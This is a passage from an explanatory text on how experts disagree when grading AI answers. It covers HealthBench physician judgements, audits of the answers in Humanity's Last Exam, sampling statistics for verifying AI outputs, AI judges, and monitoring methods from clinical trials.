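In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI, physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases that each paired one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of the cases.

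Only two physicians judged each case in 94.1 percent of the data, so the 22.5 percent disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Pairs of physicians would disagree that often if the profession were evenly split on 45 percent of the cases and unanimous on the rest. They would also disagree about that often if 87 percent of physicians agreed on each case. Two opinions per case are too few to show whether nearly half of the cases are controversial or hardly any are.

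Borgohain and Mariathas examined whether disagreement depends on the quality of the answer, using the share of favourable judgements as a stand-in for quality. Physicians disagreed in 38.5 percent of cases in the lowest-quality group, where fewer than half of the judgements were favourable, but in only 1.9 percent in the near-unanimous group, where more than 94 percent were favourable.

Borgohain and Mariathas caution that part of this pattern is built into the measure, because they calculated quality from the same judgements that define disagreement. If 94 percent of the judgements are favourable, only 6 percent can conflict with them, so at most 12 percent of pairs can disagree. When the researchers left each case's own judgements out of its quality score, the pattern remained but explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. They conclude that physicians agree on clearly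 good and clearly bad answers and split over those in between. That is plausible, though the 38.5 percent figure combines the clearly bad answers with many middling ones.

A few strict or lenient physicians accounted for little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty didn't agree more often, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had received.

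A team therefore can't expect to solve the problem by replacing its harshest reviewer. It will also struggle to predict which answers will divide its experts. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict this from features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. Given one case that had divided the physicians and one that hadn't, their best model using such features identified the divisive case 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For now, the only dependable way to find out whether experts disagree about an answer is to ask more than one of them.

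### Missing information and real ambiguity

For 8,526 of the cases, another group of physicians had already recorded whether the user's question involved any uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the disagreement rates:

| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
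| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians had about 2.5 times the odds of disagreeing when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Their odds of disagreeing were practically the same whether or not medicine had a clear answer. This is surprising, because one would expect them to disagree most when there is no clear answer.

Experts do disagree more about some borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3 percent overall but only 48 percent for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't clearly cancerous. The pathologists' results may differ from those in HealthBench because the two groups had different decisions to make. A pathologist has to put the tissue in one category, while the HealthBench physicians only had to decide whether an AI's answer was acceptable. Two physicians who both think the evidence is unclear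 can easily agree that an answer describing it as unclear is good.

Average disagreement across the three groups is 19.2 percent, the same rate that Borgohain and Mariathas found for HealthBench's questions about hedging, which test how well an AI expresses uncertainty. The cases in the table therefore probably come from that part of the test. If so, the result means that experts can agree on whether an answer has described the ambiguity properly, not that they agree about ambiguous medicine.

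The finding about missing information seems more reliable because a separate set of labels supports it. Physicians had sorted 3,230 cases by whether the question gave enough context, and disagreement was 35.3 percent in cases without enough context, compared with 25.8 percent in the others. If filling every gap brought the 28.0 percent down to 13.2, average disagreement in the 8,526 cases would fall from 19.2 to about 13.3 percent. This estimate is optimistic because questions with missing information may be harder in other ways too. The uncertainty labels explain only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause.

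Some of the disagreement among the HealthBench physicians may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia only 53 percent of the time. Nobody has tested the HealthBench physicians this way, so we don't know how much of their disagreement would disappear on a second reading.

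### Allowing for agreement by chance

Two people can agree often without having any insight in common. If two reviewers each approve 90 percent of answers at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report a chance-corrected measure called kappa (κ):

κ = (*observed agreement* − *agreement expected by chance*) / (1 − *agreement expected by chance*)

Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models label each HealthBench criterion as factual, procedural or normative, and the models agreed 80 percent of the time. Because the models called most criteria normative, chance alone would have produced 65 percent agreement. Kappa was therefore (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.43, which researchers usually call moderate.

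Roughly the same calculation applies to the physicians' judgements. The physicians agreed in 77.5 percent of cases, and 77 percent of all their judgements were favourable. Two physicians who each gave favourable judgements at random 77 percent of the time would agree in about 65 percent of cases. Kappa is therefore about 0.36, ignoring the few cases with more than two physicians.

Mental-health diagnosis has a similar problem. In the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for the most reliable of the 23 diagnoses and below 0.20 for the least reliable. For major depression it was 0.28, even though the clinicians worked from written criteria. If an AI system suggests from a description that someone has major depression and one clinician agrees, a second clinician might well disagree.

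Kappa is useful for exposing reviewers who approve nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 answers and each rejects five, but they never reject the same one. They agree on 90 answers, but chance alone would produce agreement on an average of 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero despite the high raw agreement.

Good reviewers can still have a low kappa. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, two reviewers might both reject it and each also reject a different correct answer. They have missed no errors and agree on 98 answers, yet their kappa is only 0.49. Teams should therefore also look at the counts, especially how many answers both reviewers rejected.

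Kappa also can't reveal shared errors. Two specialists who learned the same outdated rule will have an excellent kappa on questions about it. The same caution applies when a company announces that its AI agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another. HealthBench, for example, uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers, and that model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. On questions that divide physicians, an AI can meet that standard and still often be wrong.

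### How experts approved the answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the test that included the question about the opened ampule, is probably the best-documented case of experts approving answers that other experts later disputed. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

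Several AI models tried to answer each question before a person reviewed it. The organisers kept a question only if the models failed, although they allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this stage.

A filter that removes questions when models match the reference answer also keeps a disproportionate share of questions whose reference answer is wrong. If a model answers such a question correctly, it appears to have failed, and the question stays in. In an invented example, contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer. The models match the reference answer on 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of those remain. They match it on 10 percent of the faulty ones, so 45 remain. Faulty questions have gone from 5 percent of the submissions to 19 percent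 of the remaining set.

The same thing happens when a team collects the answers on which its AI and its expert disagree. The collection will contain an unusually large share of both the AI's mistakes and the expert's. It would be wrong to score the AI on that collection by treating the expert's answers as the truth.

Human reviewers could have caught many of the faulty questions, but the organisers didn't ask them to do a full check. An earlier version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reproduces the instructions. Each question got one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field, who scored it mainly on whether it was difficult, original and precise. They were also supposed to check that the answer was plausible, but they could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Each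 review was expected to take three to five minutes.

A reviewer who doubted the answer could mark the question "Unsure", but a reviewer who spends four minutes on a question that took years of study to write will rarely have a definite reason for doubt. In a second round, the organisers and some of the more thorough reviewers picked the best questions. They could see the first-round comments, so their approval was not independent of the first round.

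After these reviews, the organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search. That makes sense in a test of what AI models know, but it also removed the questions that were easiest for anyone to check against a source. The organisers later offered rewards for reports of errors in the released test.

### The audits

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using its own literature-search agent, Crow, and independent experts. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly conflicted with 29 percent of the reference answers (95 percent confidence interval, ±3.7 percentage points). About half of the answers had support in the literature. The remaining 20 percent or so were "nuanced", which Ríos says means the verdict could depend on interpretation.

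The nuanced answers make the 29 percent less precise than its confidence interval suggests. If all of them were wrong, the share of wrong answers would be closer to half. FutureHouse also has an interest in the result, because it builds literature-search agents and benefits from evidence that searching the literature exposes experts' mistakes. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the audit, but it is a reason to look closely at the reply.

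The test's creators reported from their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. They estimated 15.4 percent for the public test as a whole, based on an audit in which students from top American universities fully solved a sample of questions and discussed the errors they found with the organisers and the questions' authors until they reached a consensus. The sample was 200 questions according to the published paper and 300 according to the earlier version. With 200 questions, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 percent.

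The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI give three reasons why audits like FutureHouse's can overstate the problem. Some of these reasons are much better than others.

Their best argument is that one reviewer isn't enough. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate in biology, chemistry and health would have risen from 18 to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's figure. But while some dissenters presumably changed their minds during discussion because of the evidence, others may simply have deferred to the author, as second reviewers did in the pilot work by Huang and colleagues.

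The creators also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't verify from the literature. That could explain why an auditor finds no support for an answer, but it is a weaker explanation for the 29 percent, which counts answers that published research contradicts. Relying on unpublished experiments also fits poorly with the paper's claim that every answer is easy to verify, because someone outside the contributor's laboratory can't tell an unpublished discovery from a mistake.

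The remaining argument is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so auditors shouldn't demand proof that the answer is true. This is a reasonable defence of the question about what adult snakeflies eat. Its author reasoned that several options named species found only in New Zealand, where no snakeflies live, which makes nectar seem sensible even without a good source. But only 24 percent of the test's questions are multiple-choice. The ampule question wasn't one of them, and USP's standard directly contradicts its answer.

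Some disputes are about the question more than the answer. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that papers listing the noble gases found on Earth don't include it. Whether the answer is wrong depends on whether "noble gas" is defined by an element's column in the periodic table or by its behavior, so settling the dispute requires a clearer question rather than more expertise.

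### Sorting all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole test. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its author's explanation. AI models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed sharply from the reference. Internal experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions without changes.

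When a question seemed faulty but repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction that kept what the question was meant to test. Internal experts then chose between the proposals or combined them. The project revised and approved 1,143 questions this way. The other 689 remain uncertain, and each is labeled with the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

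Some revisions corrected ambiguous wording or a faulty explanation, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. A question marked "uncertain" isn't necessarily wrong either. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answer objectively. They treated other subjects cautiously, so the 689 uncertain questions could easily include a good one about poetry.

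The eight AI models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Scores should rise like this if the corrections are right. But the experts also saw AI answers as part of their evidence, and if these sometimes persuaded an expert to make a wrong correction, the models' scores would rise then too. The higher scores are therefore not independent confirmation of the corrections. Zhai and colleagues also have a stake in how such tests turn out, because they work at Alibaba, including its Qwen team, which develops AI models.

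### What each figure measures

The published figures range from 15 to 46 percent, but they count different things.

| Figure | Questions covered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (test's creators) | A sample of the public test | Answers that experts disputed after discussion |
| 18% (test's creators) | Biology, chemistry and health | Answers that experts disputed under review by several people, with a reply from the author |
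| 25% (test's creators) | The same | Answers that at least one expert disputed |
| 29% (FutureHouse) | 321 questions in chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts |
| 46% (Zhai and colleagues) | All 2,500 | Questions with a fault that experts could repair |
| 28% (Zhai and colleagues) | All 2,500 | Questions that experts could not settle |

None of these figures is the exact share of wrong answers, because experts may dispute a right answer or all accept a wrong one, and published research may be out of date. For chemistry and biology, the true share is most likely between a sixth and a third, and the audits so far don't allow a more precise estimate.

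Errors in the reference answers can mislead anyone who chooses an AI system by its test scores. If 18 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 82 percent, and a system that scores 90 must be reproducing some of the errors. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a related calculation about medical AI. When experts would give the same reference answer only 70 percent of the time, the AI's measured agreement with the reference answer can range from 40 to 100 percent. On questions that divide experts, the score partly reflects which expert wrote the reference answer.

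### Finding out why experts disagree

When experts disagree about an AI answer, the most useful next step is to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause, and a vote doesn't reveal it. Each expert should first reread the answer and the evidence independently, since some disagreements come from careless mistakes. If they still disagree, it helps to ask each of them separately what they think the facts are, what they would do, and what information would change their mind.

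| What the experts say | Kind of borderline case | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "It depends on something I haven't been told." | Missing information | Get it from the source |
| They cite different studies, or draw different conclusions from the same ones. | Conflicting evidence | Read the whole body of evidence and have independent experts adjudicate |
| They agree on the facts and the risks but recommend different things. | Different values or tolerance of risk | Report the split |

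One dispute can belong to more than one row. Two doctors may seem to differ in how cautious they are when one believes the risk is five times as high as the other does. Asking each for a numerical estimate of the risk quickly reveals this.

### When information is missing

Suppose an AI system tells a tenant that she has to move out within 30 days. One housing lawyer agrees because they assume she has a monthly tenancy, and another disagrees because they assume her lease has a fixed end date. Neither is wrong about the law. A third lawyer would only add another assumption, but reading the lease takes five minutes and would probably settle the disagreement.

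The missing source is often a record of the particular case rather than a reference work. It may be a patient's latest blood test, the signed version of a contract, or the dates that a chart covers. Both experts should see the same record, and so should the AI if someone asks it again. Otherwise the team won't know whether an answer changed because of the new information or only because a different reader gave it.

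If nobody can get the information, the answer can include the conditions it depends on. The two lawyers would probably both accept "30 days if the tenancy is monthly, but not if the lease has a fixed end date". That answer is better than the AI's, and the tenant can see from it what to look up.

### When the evidence conflicts

Sometimes everyone has the same facts about the case, but the studies conflict. Counting experts is then a poor substitute for reading the research, because five experts may all be relying on the same review article. Someone has to collect the relevant studies, including those that contradict the AI's answer, and work out why they differ. This may resolve the dispute, as it did for the gene CHEK2 once a reader looked beyond a single small result.

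If it doesn't, independent experts should adjudicate. The experience with Humanity's Last Exam suggests how to organise this:

1. At least two experts write down their verdicts and the evidence for them without seeing each other's, or the AI's answer.
2. They exchange evidence. Anyone who changes their verdict names the document or argument that changed it, so that others can tell persuasion from deference.
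3. Someone who didn't write the original answer decides between the remaining views.
4. "Uncertain" is an acceptable result. The record then says what caused the uncertainty and who might be able to resolve it, as Zhai and colleagues did for their 689 questions.

Checking the primary sources is slow, so it only makes sense when the possible loss from a wrong answer justifies the time. For a smaller decision, it may be enough to treat the answer as unproven and choose the option that would do the least harm if the answer is wrong.

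An "uncertain" result also changes what counts as a correct AI answer. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a treatment works, a correct answer says that the evidence is mixed and explains why. An AI that flatly says the treatment works is wrong, even though half of the experts would agree with it. If the HealthBench result holds up, experts can check answers about mixed evidence fairly reliably, since the physicians disagreed no more about questions with genuine medical ambiguity than about those with none.

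### When experts weigh the risks differently

HealthBench lists tolerance of risk and perceived severity among the reasons physicians disagree. Imagine, with invented numbers, a patient considering a drug that lowers her risk of a stroke from 4 to 2 percent a year but raises her risk of serious bleeding from 1 to 2.5 percent. An AI system recommends the drug. Two cardiologists accept all four numbers, but one would prescribe the drug and the other wouldn't, because they differ on how bad a serious bleed is compared with a stroke.

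Neither check can settle this disagreement. A trial report can confirm the percentages but not how much the patient should fear a stroke. Asking 20 more cardiologists would only show how common each attitude is among them. The accept threshold doesn't resolve it either, because it depends on the size of the loss, which is what they disagree about.

An honest report discloses the split to whoever will live with the consequences, in this case the patient. It gives the facts everyone accepts, how many experts recommended each option, and their reasons. For example: "All five cardiologists accept these risks. Three would prescribe the drug because a stroke is more likely to leave lasting disability. Two would not, because you have fallen twice this year." The patient may know whether a stroke or a bleed worries her more. It is also worth checking whether her falls put her own risk of bleeding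 above 2.5 percent, since that is a question of fact.

Anyone who cites an expert's agreement should also say how many experts they asked. If 40 percent of cardiologists would agree with the AI, a person who keeps asking until one agrees has a 78 percent chance of finding one within three attempts. It would then be true that a cardiologist confirmed the answer, but the patient would learn almost nothing from hearing it.

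## What to check when there are too many answers to check

A hospital that uses an AI system to copy 10,000 entries out of old patient records can often tolerate a few mistakes. If it doesn't have time to check every entry, a random sample can show roughly how many are wrong. A lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief can't tolerate a single invented case. If there isn't time to check every claim, the lawyer still needs to know whether anything at all is wrong, and a sample is little help with that unless it covers most of the brief.

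### Many separate answers

In a random sample, every answer is equally likely to be chosen. If 1 percent of a large set of answers are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A team that checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent.

Lijo's audit figures come from the general version, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* checks that find no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the 20 comes from the remaining 5 percent of doubt, which is one in 20. The size of the whole set hardly affects this rate, but at the same rate a larger set contains more errors. An error rate of 1 percent in a million answers means 10,000 mistakes.

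Suppose the hospital will use its 10,000 entries to decide whether to stop giving patients a drug. Only 200 entries affect the decision, such as those that record deaths and serious side effects. The other 9,800 are background, such as the ward and the date of admission. The team checks all 200 against the patients' records, along with a random 300 of the other 9,800. At five minutes per check, this takes about 42 hours, while checking every entry would take 833.

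If all 300 are right, up to 1 percent of the 9,800 entries, or about 98, may still be wrong. (The exact limit is 95, because the team draws from a finite list and never picks the same entry twice.) There may well be fewer errors or none, but the team can claim only that the background data are probably at least 99 percent right.

If the sample does contain errors, the limit rises quickly:

| Errors found in the 300 | Best estimate for the 9,800 | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
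|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 98 |
| 1 | 33 | About 155 |
| 2 | 65 | About 206 |
| 3 | 98 | About 253 |

The team should also look at what the errors have in common. If all three come from handwritten notes, checking the rest of the handwritten notes will do more good than another 300 random checks.

The calculation works only if the sample is random. The first 300 entries in the file are not a random sample, and they may all come from the same ward or year. Checking 30 entries for each of ten patients is less work, since it means opening only ten records, but it can easily miss errors that are concentrated in a few records, as they would be if the AI misread whole records.

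A clean sample is also weak evidence about small groups within it. If 5 percent of the entries come from handwritten notes, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and 15 clean checks do not rule out an error rate of about 18 percent in that group. A team that cares about handwritten notes has to sample them separately.

When an entry differs from the record, the checker should find out which one is wrong before counting an error. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of how clinical trials check their data, distinguishes an error (an incorrect value) from a discrepancy (two values that differ, either of which may be incorrect).

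### One long document

A low error rate isn't good enough when one false claim can spoil the whole document. If one of 80 claims is false, a reviewer has to check 76 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works out how much confidence a partial check justifies. In its model, a document is either reliable or contains a certain number of false claims. The checker picks some claims at random and passes the document if all of them are right. A reliable document always passes, while an unreliable one passes only if none of its false claims are picked.

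Take a document of *n* claims, two of them false, and a checker who picks *b* claims. The chance that the checker misses one particular false claim is (*n* − *b*)/*n*. Given that, the chance of also missing the other is (*n* − *b* − 1)/(*n* − 1). The chance of missing both is therefore:

*q* = ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) × ((*n* − *b* − 1)/(*n* − 1))

If the document was equally likely to be reliable or bad before the check, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is reliable after a clean check is 1/(1 + *q*). For that probability to be at least 80 percent, *q* must be at most one quarter.

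With ten claims and five checks, *q* is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22 percent, and confidence rises to 82 percent. Four checks would give only 75 percent. With 80 claims, 39 checks fall just short of 80 percent confidence, while 40 lower *q* to 24.7 percent and raise confidence to just over 80 percent. In both cases the checker has to check about half of the claims, which leaves about a one-in-two chance of missing each false claim and a one-in-four chance of missing both. For 90 percent confidence, Bańka and Chudziak calculate that the checker needs 7 checks for ten claims and 53 for 80.

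As an AI system improves, someone has to read more of a document before a check that finds no errors means much, because errors are harder to find when there are fewer of them. For the 80-claim document, extending the same formula to other numbers of false claims gives 19 checks for 80 percent confidence if a bad document contains five false claims, but 60 if it contains only one.

A few spot checks on a long document provide very little evidence that it contains no errors. Suppose 90 percent of an AI's documents contain no false claims and the rest contain two each. If a reader spot-checks five claims in an 80-claim document and finds no errors, the probability that the whole document is free of errors rises from 90 to about 91 percent.

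Bańka and Chudziak tested the model with claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims that people have labelled as supported by evidence or not. They assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 bad documents for each combination of length and number of errors, and ran 20 random checks on each document. When five claims were checked, bad documents with two false claims passed 22 percent of the time if they had ten claims in total and 88 percent if they had 80. The probability that a document that passed was reliable fell from 82 to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent before the check. The results for FEVER, a similar dataset with text evidence only, were almost identical.

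When bad documents had five false claims among 80, raising the number of checks from three to ten cut the share that passed from 82 to 50 percent, which was still too high. When one in five claims in a bad document was false, whatever its length, confidence after five clean checks fell much less as documents got longer, from 82 percent for ten claims to 76 percent for 80.

These tests confirm the arithmetic more than the model. The documents were random collections of claims rather than AI-written texts, and every check was correct. In a real report, false claims may cluster because they come from the same misread source, and some matter far more than others. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge both limits.

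They advise increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the document. Limiting the length is usually better. An AI report with 200 claims needs 100 random checks for 80 percent confidence under the same assumptions. If the decision depends on only 12 of those claims, a checker can verify all 12 in about an hour and delete the rest or mark them as unchecked. A lawyer has to check every citation in a court filing, and a draft with fewer citations is safer and quicker to check.

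### Deciding where to look

A team that can't check every answer makes the best use of its time by starting with those that carry the largest expected loss per minute of checking. An answer with a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 error has an expected loss of $10, and one with a 10 percent chance of a $50 error has an expected loss of $5. The $1,000 answer comes first unless it takes more than twice as long to check.

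Stakes are usually easier to judge than the chance of an error. Good reasons to check an answer include a low confidence score, a different answer when the AI is asked the same question again, a poor scan, or a field in which the tool has done badly before. But a team that checks only the doubtful answers will miss the errors the AI made confidently.

An AI's confident answers can easily contain more errors in total than its uncertain ones. Suppose the AI marks 800 of the hospital's 9,800 background entries as uncertain, and one in 20 of those is wrong, compared with one in 100 of the other 9,000. The uncertain entries then contain 40 errors and the confident ones contain 90, so checking all 800 uncertain entries would still miss more than two-thirds of the errors.

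Some AI systems give almost no warning when an answer is wrong. Hajihashemi and Shen had two small AI models score answers to mathematics problems from 0 to 1, and even the wrong answers got average scores of 0.83 to 0.84.

Warning signs designed by people can also be poor predictors of problems. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (2018), Stenning, Cragg and colleagues studied three large cancer trials whose central staff looked for signs of trouble at each hospital, such as missing forms and frequent departures from the trial's rules. Inspectors visited 42 hospitals with many warning signs and 42 similar hospitals with few, and found at least one new major or critical problem at 88.1 percent of the hospitals with many signs and 81 percent of the others.

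Many of these problems concerned asking patients to renew their consent, often because of minor updates about side effects. When consent renewal problems were excluded, the gap was much wider, at 85.7 percent compared with 59.5 percent. The warning signs were somewhat useful, but visiting only the hospitals with many warning signs would have missed serious problems at more than half of the rest.

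Some checks should therefore go to answers picked at random, including those that look fine, as the hospital's 300 checks do. If the team also checks 100 entries because they look doubtful, it should keep those results separate when it estimates the error rate. If the suspicions were good, mixing them in would make the entries as a whole look worse than they are. The rule of three also doesn't apply to a sample picked on suspicion.

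### Letting an AI judge go first

An AI judge reads another system's answers and accepts or flags each one. It can read all 10,000 answers in the time a person needs for a few, so people can concentrate on the ones it flags. But it may also accept wrong answers. To measure how often it does, a team has to check random samples of both the accepted and the flagged answers against the sources, and the checkers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first.

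In this invented example, the judge has read 10,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Random sample checked against sources | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong answers in the sample | 6 | 40 |
| Estimated wrong answers in total | 180 | 400 |

The judge accepted 180 of an estimated 580 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 31 percent, even though only 2 percent of the answers it accepted are wrong. The 31 percent is a rough estimate based on six errors, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent. If that range is too wide for the decision, the team should check more of the accepted answers.

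*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing the judge against existing labels, without checking the sources, can go badly wrong. The paper studies AI systems that answer questions by writing database queries. A filter lets the system answer only when it is confident enough, and the researchers set the filter so that no more than 10 percent of questions should get a wrong answer.

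Setting such a filter requires labeling past answers as right or wrong, usually by running the AI's query and a reference query on the same database and checking whether they return the same table. But two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance. Two database experts who judged the answers without seeing the automatic labels found wrong answers on 20 percent of questions for one AI model and 17.2 percent for another, about twice the intended limit.

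A stricter automatic test, which compares the queries on several databases, could not replace the experts. They judged wrong 15 to 18 percent of the answers it accepted and only about 36 percent of those it rejected. The experts reviewed answers from just two of the four models in the study, and experts also make mistakes. Still, anyone considering an AI judge with a stated error rate should ask who or what decided which answers were wrong.

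A measured false-pass rate also goes out of date. The team needs a new sample if it changes the AI that writes the answers, the judge, or the kind of document both work on.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

When answers keep arriving, a team can let software decide which ones need an expensive check. Hajihashemi and Shen's algorithm, OMVV, keeps the two thresholds and random rechecks of Kiyani and colleagues' method, but uses several AI judges, each with its own pair of thresholds. For each answer, it picks one judge, usually one whose scores have matched the expensive check well for its price. It then combines the judge's score with the share of the AI's other attempts at the question that reached the same answer. If the result falls between that judge's thresholds, the answer goes to the expensive check.

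Suppose the user will tolerate the judge accepting 20 percent of wrong answers. The upper threshold goes up each time the thorough check finds a wrong answer that the judge accepted, and comes down by a quarter as much each time it finds one that the judge did not accept. These changes balance when the judge accepts one wrong answer in five. Because the algorithm rechecks only some of the accepted answers, it gives more weight to each error found among them. If it rechecks one in 20, each error counts 20 times.

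Hajihashemi and Shen tested the algorithm with two small AI judges, one costing a tenth as much as the expensive check and the other a fifth. They compared it with the earlier method, run with each judge on its own. They set both tolerated error rates at 20 percent.

| Task | False passes, cheaper judge | False passes, dearer judge | False passes, OMVV | Cost of OMVV compared with checking everything |
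|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition-style mathematics | 77% | 58% | 16% | 31% |
| Logic puzzles | 56% | 84% | 18% | 37% |
| Factual questions | 40% | 33% | 20% | 28% |
| Algebra | 48% | 26% | 14% | 26% |

The single judges also had self-adjusting thresholds and the same 20 percent target, but they missed it on every task, sometimes by a factor of four. Setting a target in software therefore doesn't guarantee meeting it. Even in theory, results can exceed the target somewhat over a limited number of answers, so a team should measure its actual false passes.

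OMVV did better partly because it switched between judges. In the mathematics test, it chose the cheaper judge for 55 percent of easy problems but only 19 percent of hard ones, without labels showing which were hard. Hajihashemi and Shen also credit the agreement among the AI's own attempts, which helped separate right answers from wrong ones when the judges' scores barely differed.

The method is promising for large streams of answers with clear verdicts, but it has two weaknesses. On mathematics and factual questions, the expensive check was itself an AI model, GPT-4o, so a false pass there means only that a small AI accepted an answer a larger one would have rejected. The algorithm also doesn't enforce a budget. The user decides how heavily cost counts against accuracy in the choice of judge, but the total cost depends on how many answers fall between the thresholds, so a team with time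 for only 500 source checks has to keep count itself.

### What clinical trials have already tested

Clinical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Hospital staff copy data from patients' medical records into the trial's database, and monitors check the database against those records. This source data verification can take up to 30 percent of a trial's budget, according to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

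Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, tested whether monitors of clinical trials need to check everything. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to one of two approaches. At some sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient. At the others, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but usually checked other key data for only a fifth to a half of patients, depending on the site's record.

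Independent auditors, who didn't know which approach a site had used, then looked for major problems. They found at least one for 64.2 percent of patients at the sites with full checking and for 59.2 percent at the others. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found no sign that full checking was better. They estimate that full checking could reduce the share of patients with problems by at most 8.2 percentage points. It took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

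More worryingly, about 60 percent of patients in both groups had a major problem. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blamed trial rules that were too complicated or ambiguous, which checking afterwards could not fix. An AI extraction project can go wrong in the same way. If the instructions don't specify whether "start date" means the first prescription or the first dose, it is better to rewrite them and run the AI again than to check more entries.

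Full checking did seem to help with serious side effects that staff had reported late or not at all. Of these, 18 percent remained unreported at the fully checked sites, compared with 31 percent at the others. The study also left out high-risk trials, for which the risk-based approach requires almost as much checking as the full one, so it supports checking less when the stakes are moderate but not when they are highest.

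Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, reaches a similar conclusion with moderate certainty. In two large studies combined, the risk of major or critical findings was nearly the same under both approaches (ratio 1.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). In another study, monitors found such problems for 6.4 percent of participants at sites they visited every year and 3.8 percent at sites that only central and local staff monitored. Skipping the visits therefore left some problems undetected, but none that seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. The visits cost an extra $2 million.

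Abbasi and colleagues describe an even more expensive check. Their trial of treatments for severe COVID-19 ran without source data verification because of the pandemic, but one of its funders demanded it afterwards. Monitors checked 340,532 data fields and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36 percent. The changes moved the recorded day of recovery for nine patients and added two previously unrecorded side effects, but did not alter the conclusions about any drug. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 per corrected field.

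Errors were rare partly because staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and some hospitals transferred laboratory results automatically. A trial with messier data might gain more from verification. The monitors and hospitals also chose which patients to check, so the sample was not random and the 0.36 percent may not hold for the other patients.

Even when errors are rare, software can't find them all without the source. In *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits*, another study of trial data, about 40 percent of the errors in critical data could be found only by comparing the data with the source. They affected 2.1 percent of the critical data.

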